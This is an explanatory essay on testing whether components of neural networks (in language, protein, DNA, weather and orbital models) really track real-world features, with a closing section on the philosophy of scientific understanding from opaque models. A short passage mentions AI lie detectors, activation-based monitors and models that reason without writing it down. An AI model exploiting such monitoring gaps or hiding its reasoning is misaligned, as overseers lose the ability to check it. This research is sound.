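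A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a latent that fires on one word or one amino acid. Such latents are easy to describe, and Simon and Zou's shuffled model had hundreds of them for amino acids. But no latent from that model matched a binding site or a structural motif, because these depend on the surrounding sequence and the shuffled model had learned nothing about which sequences form them. Matching latents against annotations of such context-dependent features can therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one even where automated descriptions can't. The correlation of 0.72 for Claude's descriptions would be more informative alongside the same figure for the shuffled model.

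Even demanding annotations cover only what people already know. In the binding-site example, 50 of the latent's 200 firings counted as errors. If 30 of them were real binding sites that nobody had annotated yet, the true F1 score would be 360/530, or 0.68 instead of 0.6. Only a laboratory experiment or an independent database can settle whether those sites are real. Until then, any false positive could be blamed on an incomplete database.

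### The case for autoencoders

Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to put autoencoders to practical use, for instance as lie detectors for AI, generally did no better than simpler methods. The prophage result fits this pattern. Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons measure the wrong thing. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends probes for features that already have labels and autoencoders for finding features that nobody thought to label.

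That is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes the unlabelled latents the most important ones, and they are the hardest to check. A latent that matches no annotation may track something new, a quirk of the model's design, or nothing. Simon and Zou suggest looking at unlabelled latents that fire consistently across a protein family. This narrows the search considerably, and a biologist could test the best candidates in the laboratory. But it won't help much when a latent fires consistently because the database contains many near-copies of one protein.

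Splitting can also be defended. Simon and Zou interpret the groups of related latents as showing how the model organises biology, from general barrel shapes down to one kind of barrel. The kinase latents support this interpretation. Absorption is harder to defend this way, because the general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover, and those exceptions match no boundary in nature.

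### Component-level interpretability in 2026

The largest laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models in terms of their components. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems whose solution it could measure. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

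Some of Lindsey's reasons have little to do with whether the old programme could succeed. Anthropic needs to investigate unwanted behaviour in its current models. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. But Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

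*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into text. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The description replaces an autoencoder's usual numeric latents, so nobody has to work out afterwards what each one means. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately but not for writing true descriptions, and the team checked its findings with independent methods.

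Sparse autoencoders are still widely used. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variant. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts autoencoders for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The Olmo models are especially useful for matching because their training text is public, so a researcher can look up what a latent might have come from. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) examines GraphCast again and treats its latents as candidate readouts, whose link to physical quantities still has to be tested.

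While the big laboratories are moving away from trying to explain everything in a model, Cammarata's essay argues for doing so, without autoencoders. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative ends, counted separately) had one main job. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. On this view, many neurons looked polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated things, because researchers stopped looking for an explanation too early. The neuron for cats and cars responds to V shapes, which also explains why it responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Other neurons pick up related meanings during training, like one that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

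In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the result depends more on how broad a "main meaning" may be. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too loose, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports. A proposed meaning can be tested, though. Someone who thinks a neuron detects V shapes can predict how it will respond to images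 it has never processed, and predictions based on a loose description will often be wrong.

The new methods are of limited use for protein and weather models. Natural language autoencoders start as copies of the model they explain, so they require a model that can write, and ESM-2 and GraphCast cannot. Neurons can be read directly in any network, but Cammarata relies on people recognising what activates a neuron, and few people can do that with a stretch of DNA. Probes and sparse autoencoders, scored against annotations, are still the practical way to propose a match between a component of these models and a feature of the world. The next step is to change the component, by switching a latent off or turning it up, and check whether the model's predictions change as the proposed match implies.

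## Testing whether a component really tracks the feature

Suppose the engineer has found a latent in the scan program that fires on scans with tumours and rarely on others, and the pattern holds on scans she set aside. As with a probe, the program still may not use the information the latent carries. The latent may also be responding to something that often accompanies a tumour, such as the small metal marker that doctors sometimes leave in the body after a biopsy.

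*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe for parts of speech in a language model can succeed by detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that read truth and falsehood from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and broke it down into latents. The latents that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that mattered most to the model's own answers. Switching off latents that mattered to both flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random latents.

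The engineer therefore has to intervene on the latent or on the scan. Each intervention needs a control, usually a meaningless change of the same size.

### Removing the component

To remove a component, or ablate it, the engineer holds it at a fixed value whatever the scan contains. For a direction d of length 1 in the activations, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

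where h is the list of activations for one input and μ is the average over many inputs. This sets the input's position along d to the average and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged.

Suppose the program correctly classifies 90 per cent of 1,000 scans, half of which contain a tumour. The engineer holds the tumour latent at its usual value for healthy scans, and accuracy falls to 70 per cent. When she does the same to a random latent of the same size, accuracy falls to 88 per cent. Removing almost any latent does some damage, so about 18 of the 20 lost points are specific to the tumour latent. With 1,000 scans, the sampling error is only about one and a half points.

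One random latent is a weak control because it may be unusually unimportant. If she removes 99 random latents, one at a time, and no removal causes a drop of 20 points or more, a latent no more important than the others would have had only a 1 per cent chance of causing the largest drop.

She may conclude that the program's accuracy on these scans depends on something the latent carries. To learn more about what it carries, she should look at which scans the program now gets wrong:

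| | Tumour scans right (of 500) | Healthy scans right (of 500) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 450 | 450 | 90% |
| After removal, if the program only misses tumours | 250 | 450 | 70% |
| After removal, if errors spread evenly | 350 | 350 | 70% |

If a latent tracks tumours, removing it should make the program miss some of them without raising new false alarms. Errors spread evenly between misses and false alarms would suggest that the latent does something more general, such as adjusting for contrast. But removing a latent that tracks biopsy markers could also cause only missed tumours, so this test doesn't show which of the two a latent tracks.

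The choice of fixed value also affects the result. If the latent averages 2 on healthy scans and 10 on scans with tumours, setting it to 0 takes it below its usual range, while setting it to the overall average of 6 leaves half the tumour signal in every scan. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the average as different doses of one intervention. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that using zero was so disruptive that a cut-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that harms the model least, so that the remaining harm isn't due to a badly chosen constant.

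Removing a direction can also do harm because the direction has several uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a direction linked to one kind of failure in medical language models. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, but the direction shared about 88 per cent of its signal with ordinary question answering. Pushing activations along it did not correct the errors.

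### Replacing its value

Replacing the latent's value, usually called activation patching, tests a prediction about the new answer, whereas removing the latent shows only that something breaks. The engineer records the latent's value on a scan with a tumour and inserts it while the program processes a healthy scan. If the program uses the latent to detect tumours, it should become more likely to report one. As a control, she inserts the value from another healthy scan, which should change very little.

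Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, did this with ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, three programs that predict protein structures. They looked at two common shapes, the helix and the hairpin (two strands running side by side in opposite directions). Each program refines its prediction over about 48 blocks, with one set of activations for single amino acids and another for pairs.

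In about 10,000 experiments, the team copied activations from a hairpin in one protein into a helical stretch of another, or the reverse. When they replaced the activations for both single amino acids and pairs of amino acids in every block, the donor's shape appeared in about 40 per cent of cases. They then repeated the successful cases, replacing only one of these two sets in one block at a time. Replacing the activations for single amino acids worked only in early blocks, while replacing those for pairs worked from about block 25 onwards.

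This suggested that the programs pass information from single amino acids to pairs early on. When the team cut that path in ESMFold's early blocks, almost no hairpins formed. Cutting the path from pairs back to single amino acids had little effect, so the loss of hairpins wasn't just general damage from cutting a connection.

### Raising and lowering it

Steering changes a component by a chosen amount:

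h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The usual control is a random direction of the same length, which disturbs the model as much as d does. With 2,048 activations, as in *Steering the Language Axis*, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to d, so it doesn't change the proposed feature much.

To steer electric charge, Lu and colleagues set d to the average activation of positively charged amino acids minus the average for negatively charged ones. In real hairpins, opposite charges on facing strands often help hold the strands together, so the team pushed one helix towards positive charge and its neighbour towards negative in about 500 cases per program. Hairpins formed in all three programs. As a control, they gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge in ESMFold, and the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart. The distance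 between strands also changed smoothly with α.

These results confirm the match unusually well, because general damage would not pull strands together when their charges are opposite and push them apart when their charges are alike. However, most of the original replacements failed, and the altered structures had low confidence scores and sometimes overlapping atoms. The experiments show that the programs use charge when predicting these shapes, but not that they use it as nature does.

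In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) found a direction for vortices in Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. They computed it by subtracting the average activations for smooth flows from the average for flows with vortices. Steering against this direction removed vortices, but that was weak evidence that the direction represented them. Walrus predicts the change from one moment to the next, so the intervention might simply have stopped the flow from developing beyond its smooth starting state. The team therefore steered smooth flows along the direction, and vortices formed.

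The same direction turned drifting spots in a simulated chemical reaction into spirals, although fluid vortices don't exist in that system. The direction seems to be a more general one for rotation, so "vortex" may be too narrow a label. When the starting flow was far from forming vortices, the team had to steer so strongly that the pressure and velocity became physically unrealistic.

Steering experiments also need a clear criterion for success. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steered video models towards making a ball roll right, using only random seeds for which it would otherwise roll left. With the seed fixed, any ball that rolled right did so because of the intervention. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) is stricter and requires the steered output to match the output for an input where the feature really differs. If an engineer edits a robot model's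 activations to represent a mug at a greater height, the robot should act as if the mug were at that height.

### Changing the feature in the input

None of these interventions can show whether a latent tracks tumours or biopsy markers if the two always occur together. The engineer has to edit the scans, adding only a tumour to one copy and only a marker to another. A latent that tracks tumours should respond only to the first copy. She can then add the tumour again while holding the latent at its healthy value. If the program no longer reports the tumour, its response depends on the latent.

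Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, applied this idea to five models trained on DNA. A bacterial promoter is a stretch of DNA where the cell's machinery starts copying a gene. If one part of it is weak, a nearby stretch rich in the letters A and T can compensate, but only in the right position. Cheng and Zhang compared broken promoters with compensated ones. They also compared compensated promoters with scrambled versions, which had the same letters but the helpful stretch in the wrong position.

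The best model, HyenaDNA, gave the compensated promoter a higher probability than the broken one in 63 per cent of pairs, but a higher probability than the scrambled one in only 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. In the three models with a reported figure, the probability rose with the share of A and T, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. The test was solvable, since a simple formula with about 100 parameters that took position into account scored 100 and 98 per cent on the two comparisons.

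The models therefore seem to track something that usually occurs with the feature, at least in the probabilities they assign. These probabilities measure how typical a sequence is, so a model could still encode promoter strength without these probabilities reflecting it. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) reports that Evo 2 similarly failed to distinguish DNA elements that help fold chromosomes from matched random controls.

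### Binding sites without their chemistry

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on edited proteins. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. They made three versions of CDK2, each replacing the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. One version used glycine, which removed the side chains. Another used phenylalanine, which filled the site with bulky groups. The third used amino acids with very different size and polarity than the originals.

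All four programs kept ATP in much the same position after the change to glycine. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put it entirely inside the site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. As a check, the team ran physics-based simulations of how often ATP would stay bound:

| Change to the binding site | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| All glycine | 42% |
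| All phenylalanine | 0% |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

ATP could therefore plausibly stay there after the change to glycine, which makes that result weaker evidence against the programs than the results of the other two changes. The team also repeated all three changes on 285 protein–ligand complexes with AlphaFold 3. For each change, more than half of the ligands that the program had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

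CDK2 was in the programs' training data, so memorisation could explain its result. But three of the four programs behaved the same way with an inhibitor-bound structure of the protein MEK1 that was not in their training data.

Masters and colleagues suggest that the programs relied on the protein's resemblance to its family, which usually accompanies the binding site. The edit destroyed the site but left that resemblance in place. Most of these programs look up related proteins and use them as input, and a protein with a few changed amino acids still has the same relatives, so the search probably returns the same results. The programs also have to place the ligand somewhere, so they can't easily indicate that it doesn't bind.

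The programs did respond to some changes. The team added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which weakens its binding to another enzyme. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the enzyme's pocket, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The team counted Chai-1's result as the expected response, although in their simulation glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81 per cent of the time.

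Boltz-1 also responded to charge in the hairpin experiments by Lu and colleagues. The two studies are compatible, because a program can use charge to predict a protein's shape and still rely mostly on family resemblance to place a ligand. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* extends the criticism to predicted protein shapes, which often stayed the same after mutations that should have disrupted the protein's structure.

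### Planetary orbits

To test one component at a time, researchers must first guess which component to test. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided guessing by studying how a whole model learns new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

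Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. If the model's predictions rested on this law, a little further training should be enough for it to predict forces. The team fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for formulas that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force depend only on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and left out distance. As a control, they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The transformer also generalised poorly on 100 made-up tasks based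 on the same quantities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started with no information about which bins were neighbours. A probe could recover the coordinates from the model's learned codes only with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances and forces.

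Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. Probes gave these results:

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the model with two. It seems to fit an ellipse, as the astronomer Kepler did before Newton. Someone who tested it only for forces might conclude that it had learned nothing coherent, even though it had found a different representation that was adequate for predicting orbits.

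This is a good reason not to read too much into a failed test, but it doesn't overturn the result of Vafa and colleagues. The ellipses appeared in new models, so they don't show what the original model used. The evidence for them also comes from probes without interventions, and the R² of 0.9 for the supposedly unused quantity shows how easily a probe can recover something a model may not use. Whatever the original model represented, that did not help it predict forces. This is a problem for a scientist who hopes to learn about gravity from the model, though not for one who only needs next month's positions.

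### Gene regulation or shared activity

Single-cell models learn from measurements of each gene's activity in millions of individual cells. Many use attention, which weights each pair of genes by how much the model draws on one when processing the other. Researchers have taken large weights as a sign that one gene regulates the other, but genes can also be active together because a third gene controls both.

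Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this with laboratory experiments that turned down one gene at a time. For each of 280 genes turned down, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the attention that the model Geneformer gave to the pair, then checked whether the activity of highly ranked genes had changed. Ranking by attention gave an AUC of 0.704, and ranking by simple correlation between the genes' activities gave 0.703.

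A gene's variance, or how much its activity varies from cell to cell, scored 0.881. This baseline is revealing because the variance is the same whichever gene the experimenters turned down. Genes that vary a lot seem to respond to almost anything. Adding attention to a model that already had the variance and two similar measures lowered its AUC by 0.0004.

Kendiukhov also removed attention heads, the units that compute these weights. Geneformer has 324, and Kendiukhov ranked them by how well they matched a database of known regulatory links:

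| Heads removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 best matches | 0.704 |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 |
| 50 best matches | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Removing the best-matching heads caused no larger a drop than removing random ones. Removing them did change the model's internal activations and outputs, so the intervention had an effect. But the drop for random heads was also tiny, so the result doesn't show that those heads contain the regulatory information.

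In another type of cell, attention did beat correlation, by 0.747 to 0.658, but variance still scored 0.866, and adding attention to the simple measures again contributed almost nothing. The study covers only some of the model's components and has no positive control, a case in which the method recovers regulation known to exist. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined latents in Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT. Between 29 and 59 per cent had biological annotations, but they scored only 6.2 per cent on a measure of how specifically they responded to changes in regulating genes.

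### Unnatural states

An intervention can put a model into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first value from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 · r from the centre and so well outside the circle.

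This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a serious problem if the unnatural state activates a pathway that real inputs never use, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions. The distance between altered and natural activations was a poor guide to which successes depended on a planted pathway. A better test was to hold later neurons within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same answer, and check whether the effect survived. This worked well unless every neuron in the pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination of their activations was unnatural.

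In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen had ruled out the obvious directions to change and an automatic search was used to find others, about 30 per cent of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons. An engineer who copies values between similar scans probably has less to worry about than one who uses an optimiser to find any direction that flips the verdict.

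### Compensation by other components

Removal can also make an important component look useless. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of a language model, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing a component's direct contribution to the score of the right answer with the drop after its removal. If the component contributed 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2, then

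self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

so other components made up for more than half of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions how much apparent repair is real, since the measured effect of a direction also depends on the dose.

The engineer can deal with compensation by removing the suspected backups together with the latent. If removing either alone lowers performance by 2 points but removing both lowers it by 20, the program was using at least one of them. Removing 50 heads at once, as Kendiukhov did, prevents compensation by those 50 but not by the other 274. Kendiukhov interprets the result as a sign that the relevant information is spread across the whole network.

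### Tests and the mistakes they rule out

In this table, each test rules out a mistake only if the result differs clearly from the control.

| Test | Control | Mistake it rules out | Mistake still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | Many random components of the same size | Thinking the model uses a component that it ignores | Taking a companion for the feature |
| Replace its value | A value from an input with the same label | Taking general damage for a specific effect | Taking a companion for the feature |
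| Raise or lower it | A random direction of the same length | Thinking any equally large push would do the same | Trusting an effect that arises only in unnatural states |
| Change the feature in the input and hold its companions fixed | Change the companions and leave the feature alone | Taking a companion for the feature | Crediting the wrong component, unless the test also holds the component fixed |
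| Hold later neurons within natural ranges | The same intervention without the limits | Trusting an effect that needs out-of-range neurons | Missing unnatural combinations of normal values |
| Remove suspected backups as well | Random sets of the same size | Dismissing a component because others compensate | Missing backups outside the set |
| Compare with simple measures | The simple measures alone | Crediting the model with what a simple statistic provides | Missing information in components that nobody tested |
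| Fine-tune on a new task that needs the feature | A model given the true feature | Taking good predictions for knowledge of the underlying law | Overlooking a different representation that suits the original task |

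## Connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain

Interventions can show that a model relies on a feature, but that feature may play a different role in the world. Suppose a network uses hospital records to predict who will be diagnosed with lung cancer, and an engineer establishes that it relies on prescriptions for cough medicine. Its predictions may be excellent, because undiscovered tumours often make people cough, but this doesn't show that cough medicine causes cancer. To learn about the disease from the network, a scientist also needs evidence from outside the network.

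Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a lack of such evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, is the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with neural networks, and that the networks' opacity matters much less. If she is right, a scientist who wants to understand a disease should usually study the disease rather than the network's weights. Her argument starts with a model that has no hidden parts.

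### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, could segregate neighbourhoods. His model has two kinds of coin on a checkerboard with some empty squares. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if five are of the other kind (62.5 per cent) and moves if six are (75 per cent). This continues until no coin has to move. By then the board is segregated, even though coins can stay where they are outnumbered.

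The coins represent people of two races and the empty squares represent vacant houses. On this reading, the model gives a how-possibly explanation, which shows how a phenomenon could come about without evidence that it does come about that way. To explain why a real city is segregated, someone also has to show that people there move for the same reason as in the model and that no other cause overrides it. Sullivan notes that nobody had such evidence when Schelling introduced the model. Many years later, Clark's studies of residential preferences (1991 and 1992) provided limited support. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would explain none of it, however well people understood how the model works.

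The model is still useful when we have evidence about preferences. A survey can show that people dislike being heavily outnumbered, but it can't show that such a mild preference is enough to divide a whole city.

The model also shows that many details can be left out, since it works the same way on a Go board or in any programming language. A climate model may need the factorial of 7, which a program can compute by working down from 7 or by multiplying up from 1. Both give 5,040, so a climate scientist has no reason to care which one the program uses. But someone who knew only that mixed boards went in and segregated boards came out would learn nothing about preferences. Sullivan accepts this, so she claims that scientists need some knowledge of a model, but only at a high level, and that they usually have it.

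### Three networks with the same opacity

She then compares three deep neural networks that are about equally hard to see into.

The first is Deep Patient, which Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained on the electronic records of about 700,000 patients from Mount Sinai in New York. It is a stack of three denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to restore deliberately corrupted inputs. To do this well, a network has to learn which entries in a record tend to go together. The stack produces a compact description of each patient that other programs can use to predict disease. The team tested it on 78 diseases and 76,214 patients, each of whom had at least ten records up to 2013 and at least one new diagnosis in 2014.

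*Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, a review article, reports an accuracy of over 90 per cent for the network and an improvement of up to 15 per cent over other methods. The accuracy figure means little by itself, since always predicting "no disease" is very accurate when a disease is rare. The comparison with other methods is better evidence that the network found something useful.

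Deep Patient did well at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The team hypothesized that doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of these tests does not help identify who will develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She therefore thinks a good deal of link uncertainty remains.

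Sullivan's second example is a network that classifies photographs of skin. Esteva and colleagues trained it in 2017 on labelled images of melanomas and harmless moles, and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Sullivan considers its link uncertainty low because extensive evidence connects a mole's appearance with cancer, and doctors already use appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy. Most of the training images showed white skin, which makes the network unreliable for other patients. She treats this as a limit on whom the network applies to, and thinks doctors can still learn from it about patients with white skin.

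The third network is the most controversial. In 2018 Wang and Kosinski trained it to guess sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. Given five photographs each of two people, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. They presented this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and face shape. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Most existing research also counted against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

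Because the three networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why they differ greatly in what scientists can learn from them. This is good evidence that link uncertainty limits understanding, but it doesn't show that opacity has no effect. Similarly, if three plants in the same dark cupboard get different amounts of water and grow differently, the gardener learns that water matters but not whether the plants also need light. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make essentially this objection.

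### Does the scientist have to understand the model?

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* presents the opposing intuition that scientists transfer their understanding of a model to its target, so if they don't understand the model, they have nothing to transfer.

Räz and Beisbart's reply to Sullivan depends on a distinction between two senses of "understanding", which Buijsman and Durán (2024) summarise in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Objectual understanding is knowing one's way around a subject, including which things go together, and an opaque network can add to it by revealing correlations. Explanatory understanding requires something close to a correct explanation of why a thing happens. Räz and Beisbart grant that opaque networks can provide some objectual understanding, but deny that these networks provide much explanatory understanding.

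One of their reasons is that Schelling chose the coins' rule and could state it in a sentence, whereas nobody chose or can state the rule that a network has learned. They reject the comparison with factorials for the same reason. A factorial has a short definition that gives the answer for every number, but there is no such definition of what makes an image a picture of a 7. Nobody could list the right answers either, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶.

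They also doubt that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of any disease. Sullivan's example was that it explains how it is possible for one model to predict many diseases. That is a fact about prediction, and a doctor who knows it has not learned even one way schizophrenia might arise. This objection seems right to me, because Schelling's model describes a possible mechanism, while Deep Patient at most identifies correlations that might lead someone to propose one.

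Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that researchers don't fully know why deep networks do well on new data. The same network that learns a general pattern from correctly labelled images can also memorise images with random labels. Without knowing what a network's success rests on, a scientist can't rule out a spurious correlation. One might object that spurious correlations are a matter of link uncertainty, which is Sullivan's point. Räz and Beisbart reply that the two problems can't be separated, because finding out which features a network combines, and how, is part of understanding the network.

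Sullivan agrees with Räz and Beisbart that scientists need some knowledge of what a network relies on, but disagrees with them about how much scientists must know before they can tell which outside evidence is relevant to the network. Sullivan thinks that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, can provide enough knowledge. Räz and Beisbart think that these maps reveal far too little, since each one concerns a single image and some methods produce similar maps even for a scrambled network.

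### A true correlation and the wrong question

A model can be unsuited to a scientist's question even when outside evidence confirms the correlation it learned. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) discusses a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying, so that hospitals could send the others home. An opaque neural network was the most accurate model. A more readable model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. The data did show this, but only because hospitals put asthma patients straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they did not put the network into use.

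Some invented numbers show what went wrong:

| | Died in hospital | Would die at home |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with asthma | 5% | 20% |
| Pneumonia without asthma | 10% | 12% |

The records contain only the first column of figures. A network that learned those figures perfectly would recommend sending home the patients who most needed to stay. More records from the same hospital would only confirm the 5 per cent figure.

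Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, distinguish two ways a link can fail. An empirical failure is a lack of evidence that the model is connected to the target. A representational failure occurs when the data or the model misrepresent the target, as with the pneumonia patients. Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, largely welcomes the distinction and illustrates it with that case. The distinction is useful in practice because a scientist with too little evidence can collect more, while one whose data misrepresent the target needs a different kind of data.

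Sullivan disagrees with Shech and Tamir on two other points. They compare some details of a model to the colour of the ink on a map, which never matters, and others to how the map's places are connected, which can't be dismissed as easily even if it turns out not to matter in a particular case. Sullivan replies that no detail is irrelevant in itself. The programming language makes no difference to someone studying a disease, but it may matter a great deal to someone studying why the program crashes.

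Shech and Tamir also suggest that a network helps scientists understand the relationships between the features in its data, so expecting causal explanations from it is a mistake. Sullivan objects that scientists care about those relationships only as a means of learning about the world. She thinks a model can suggest an explanation, which other research then has to justify. On both views, a trained network doesn't supply causes by itself.

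### Prediction without a mechanism

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan misdescribes what scientists lack. According to Jensen, networks trained on real data already have an empirical connection to the world, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies that the networks find. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty, and therefore compares networks with phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without describing what causes the behavior. Kepler's ellipses, a classic example, describe the paths of the planets without reference to gravity.

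This makes Deep Patient nearly the opposite of Schelling's model, which had a mechanism but no data. Miotto and colleagues had data on 700,000 people but couldn't offer a mechanism. Jensen's term fits networks like Deep Patient better than Sullivan's does. It fits the facial-image model less well, because the main problem there was that the network used hairstyles and photographic conventions, while the theory was about bones.

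*Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) also compares networks with phenomenological models, and argues that people build networks with little regard to the theories of the field they are used in. Deep Patient is a partial exception. Its developers left out HIV because behaviour strongly influences who gets it, and they first converted the records into clinically relevant categories. These choices affect what goes into the network, but they don't give it a theory of disease.

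Buijsman and Durán quote two structural biologists on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. AlphaFold accurately predicts the fold of a single haemoglobin chain without being given heme, the iron-containing molecule that the chain holds. In nature, that fold would never exist without heme. AlphaFold has learned the results of folding, and it would mislead someone who wanted to know how a chain folds in a cell.

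A missing mechanism can also limit a model's predictions. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that stands in for part of a climate model. It was accurate in conditions like those in its training data but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 degrees. According to the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, it failed because it doesn't represent the physical processes that connect the variables.

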